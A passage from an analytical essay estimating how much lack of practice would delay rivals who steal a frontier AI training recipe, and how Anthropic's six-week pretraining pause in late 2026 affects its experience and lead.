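ByteDance's record offers a rough test of the formula. The company took at most about 25 months to go from finding faults by hand to 97 percent effective training time. If it began with no experience and δ was 0.96, the formula implies that it trained about 1.4 times as much as the leader throughout, which seems very unlikely. If it only matched the leader's pace, it would have needed to start with 72 percent of the leader's experience. ByteDance had run big shared clusters before and built on open-source software, so it had a head start, but perhaps not one that large. More likely, engineers learn faster than a formula for assembly workers predicts.

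Other examples also tend to take less time than the formula predicts. *SIGMA* reports that the share of working chips rose from 86 to 98 percent in about four months, and OpenAI took about 11 months to go from rebuilding its pretraining team to releasing a new base model. The main exception is the memory-chip maker CXMT, which spent up to four years tuning a process it had allegedly stolen, but a chip process has hundreds of physical steps, unlike AI training code.

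The current gap between developers puts a rough limit on how far a lack of practice can set a rival back. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese developers have fewer chips, mostly lack the leaders' recipes and have less practice on the largest clusters. If all three disadvantages together put them no more than a year behind, the lack of practice alone is unlikely to put them two years behind.

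That argument has a weak point, because Chinese developers can train on answers generated by American models, which hides some of their disadvantages. Epoch AI guesses that this method, usually called distillation, can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though it probably can't make up for a tenfold gap. Without it, Chinese developers might be more than a year behind, and inexperience could explain some of the difference. It is also hard to tell from test scores how much cluster time a company wasted to get them. Even so, the 56 months for a rival that starts with nothing looks far too long as an estimate of how far behind its models would be.

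### Different thieves

The delay depends heavily on who has the recipe. A laboratory that already runs clusters as large as the leader's has most of the operating experience it needs. It would have to fit the code to its own network, scheduler and storage, then spend about three months on the training run, as the leader would. Inexperience with that recipe might add a few weeks. The laboratory has trained large models before, so it also has people who can tell whether the new one is learning properly.

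The delay grows if the recipe requires a much larger cluster than the laboratory has ever run. By Meta's estimates for 98,000 chips, a run with 90 days of useful work would take about three months longer with the older software than with the newer one. A thief that had the newer software would save much of that time, but Meta had little practice with it and the thief would have even less.

A rich newcomer with plenty of Nvidia chips is in a worse position. If its first run went like OPT-175B's, it would lose two to four months to failures. It might lose another three to six months if nobody noticed a problem in time and it had to throw away a first attempt. A reasonable guess is that inexperience would delay it by five to ten months in total, counting from when the cluster is ready.

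Hiring a few people who have done large training runs, renting computing power from a good provider and using AI agents to diagnose faults could cut the delay to two or three months. The newcomer would remain less efficient than the leader for a year or more afterward, but it could make up for this by spending more. At the lower learning rate, a company with half the leader's experience pays only 25 percent more for the same training.

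A state that has to use unfamiliar chips probably faces the longest delay, one to two years. Making the code fast on Huawei's chips took only a few months, but DeepSeek's first pretraining attempt on them and the planned start of its next are about two years apart. This is probably in part because DeepSeek was waiting for better hardware. A state can also pay for several attempts at once, which raises r, but a shortage of chips lowers it.

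At the pace of improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a two-year-old recipe needs eight times as much computing power as a new one. This hurts the state more than the other thieves, because its chips are also slower. It could steal a newer recipe in the meantime, and its engineers could start using that one much faster than the first, because they would have spent those two years learning to use the chips.

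### When the leader stops training

Forgetting affects leaders too, and in November 2026 one of them, Anthropic, chose to delay pretraining its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delay and called for the industry to slow down. The delay runs from November to January and will last at least six weeks. Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

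If Anthropic did no training for six weeks (1.4 months) and forgot at Lockheed's rate of about 4 percent a month, it would lose 5 to 6 percent of its experience stock, since 0.96^1.4 is about 0.945. Its next run would then need about 2 to 4 percent more cluster time, or two to three extra days in 90.

The real loss is almost certainly smaller. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a footnote in which Amodei says that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay." Engineers who run smaller jobs still deal with broken chips and bad cables, though not with faults that appear only at full size. Developers also have gaps between their biggest runs even without a delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was moving on to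 the next stage, in which case it would lose hardly any practice from the delay.

Moving people to other teams could do more harm than the six weeks. Rojas reports that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. In recent months it had already moved dozens from the same teams indefinitely. Lockheed lost experience when it shuffled workers between jobs, and something similar may have happened at OpenAI when it shifted its focus to reasoning models. The transferred employees still work at Anthropic, so their old teams can ask them for help or get them back, but the longer they stay away, the less they will know about the current system.

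A six-week stop in training raises the leader's costs by only a few percent, but it can look more damaging when measured by how long a rival needs to catch up. A rival that starts with 70 percent of the leader's experience and trains at the leader's usual pace reaches 90 percent in 27 months if the leader never stops, and in 22 months if the leader does no training for the first six weeks. The five-month difference comes mostly from the choice of 90 percent as the threshold. The rival approaches that level so slowly that a small change in the leader's experience moves the date a lot.

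Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that, in his group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that slightly underestimates the effect. The figure measures something different from the two to three extra days of training above, and the match is a coincidence. The postponement is so short mainly because Anthropic's research and development continue.

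Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, given how close the leading companies are to one another. Six weeks may also matter more than it would have a year ago. The nonprofit evaluator METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that faster pace, any months a thief spends learning to run a cluster also set it back further.

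*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who would have worse algorithms and models to steal and less capable models to distill. The size of the effect depends on how much Chinese companies rely on theft and distillation.

Better security could protect Anthropic's lead more than the lost practice reduces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting a model's parameters as a base, and a developer has to add further measures to protect its recipes. Anthropic's six weeks of work on the base would therefore not be enough to keep its training code safe. But if that work helped prevent one theft of the code, it would deny a rival a head start that might be worth 70 percent of Anthropic's experience, and Anthropic would give up at most 6 percent of its own.
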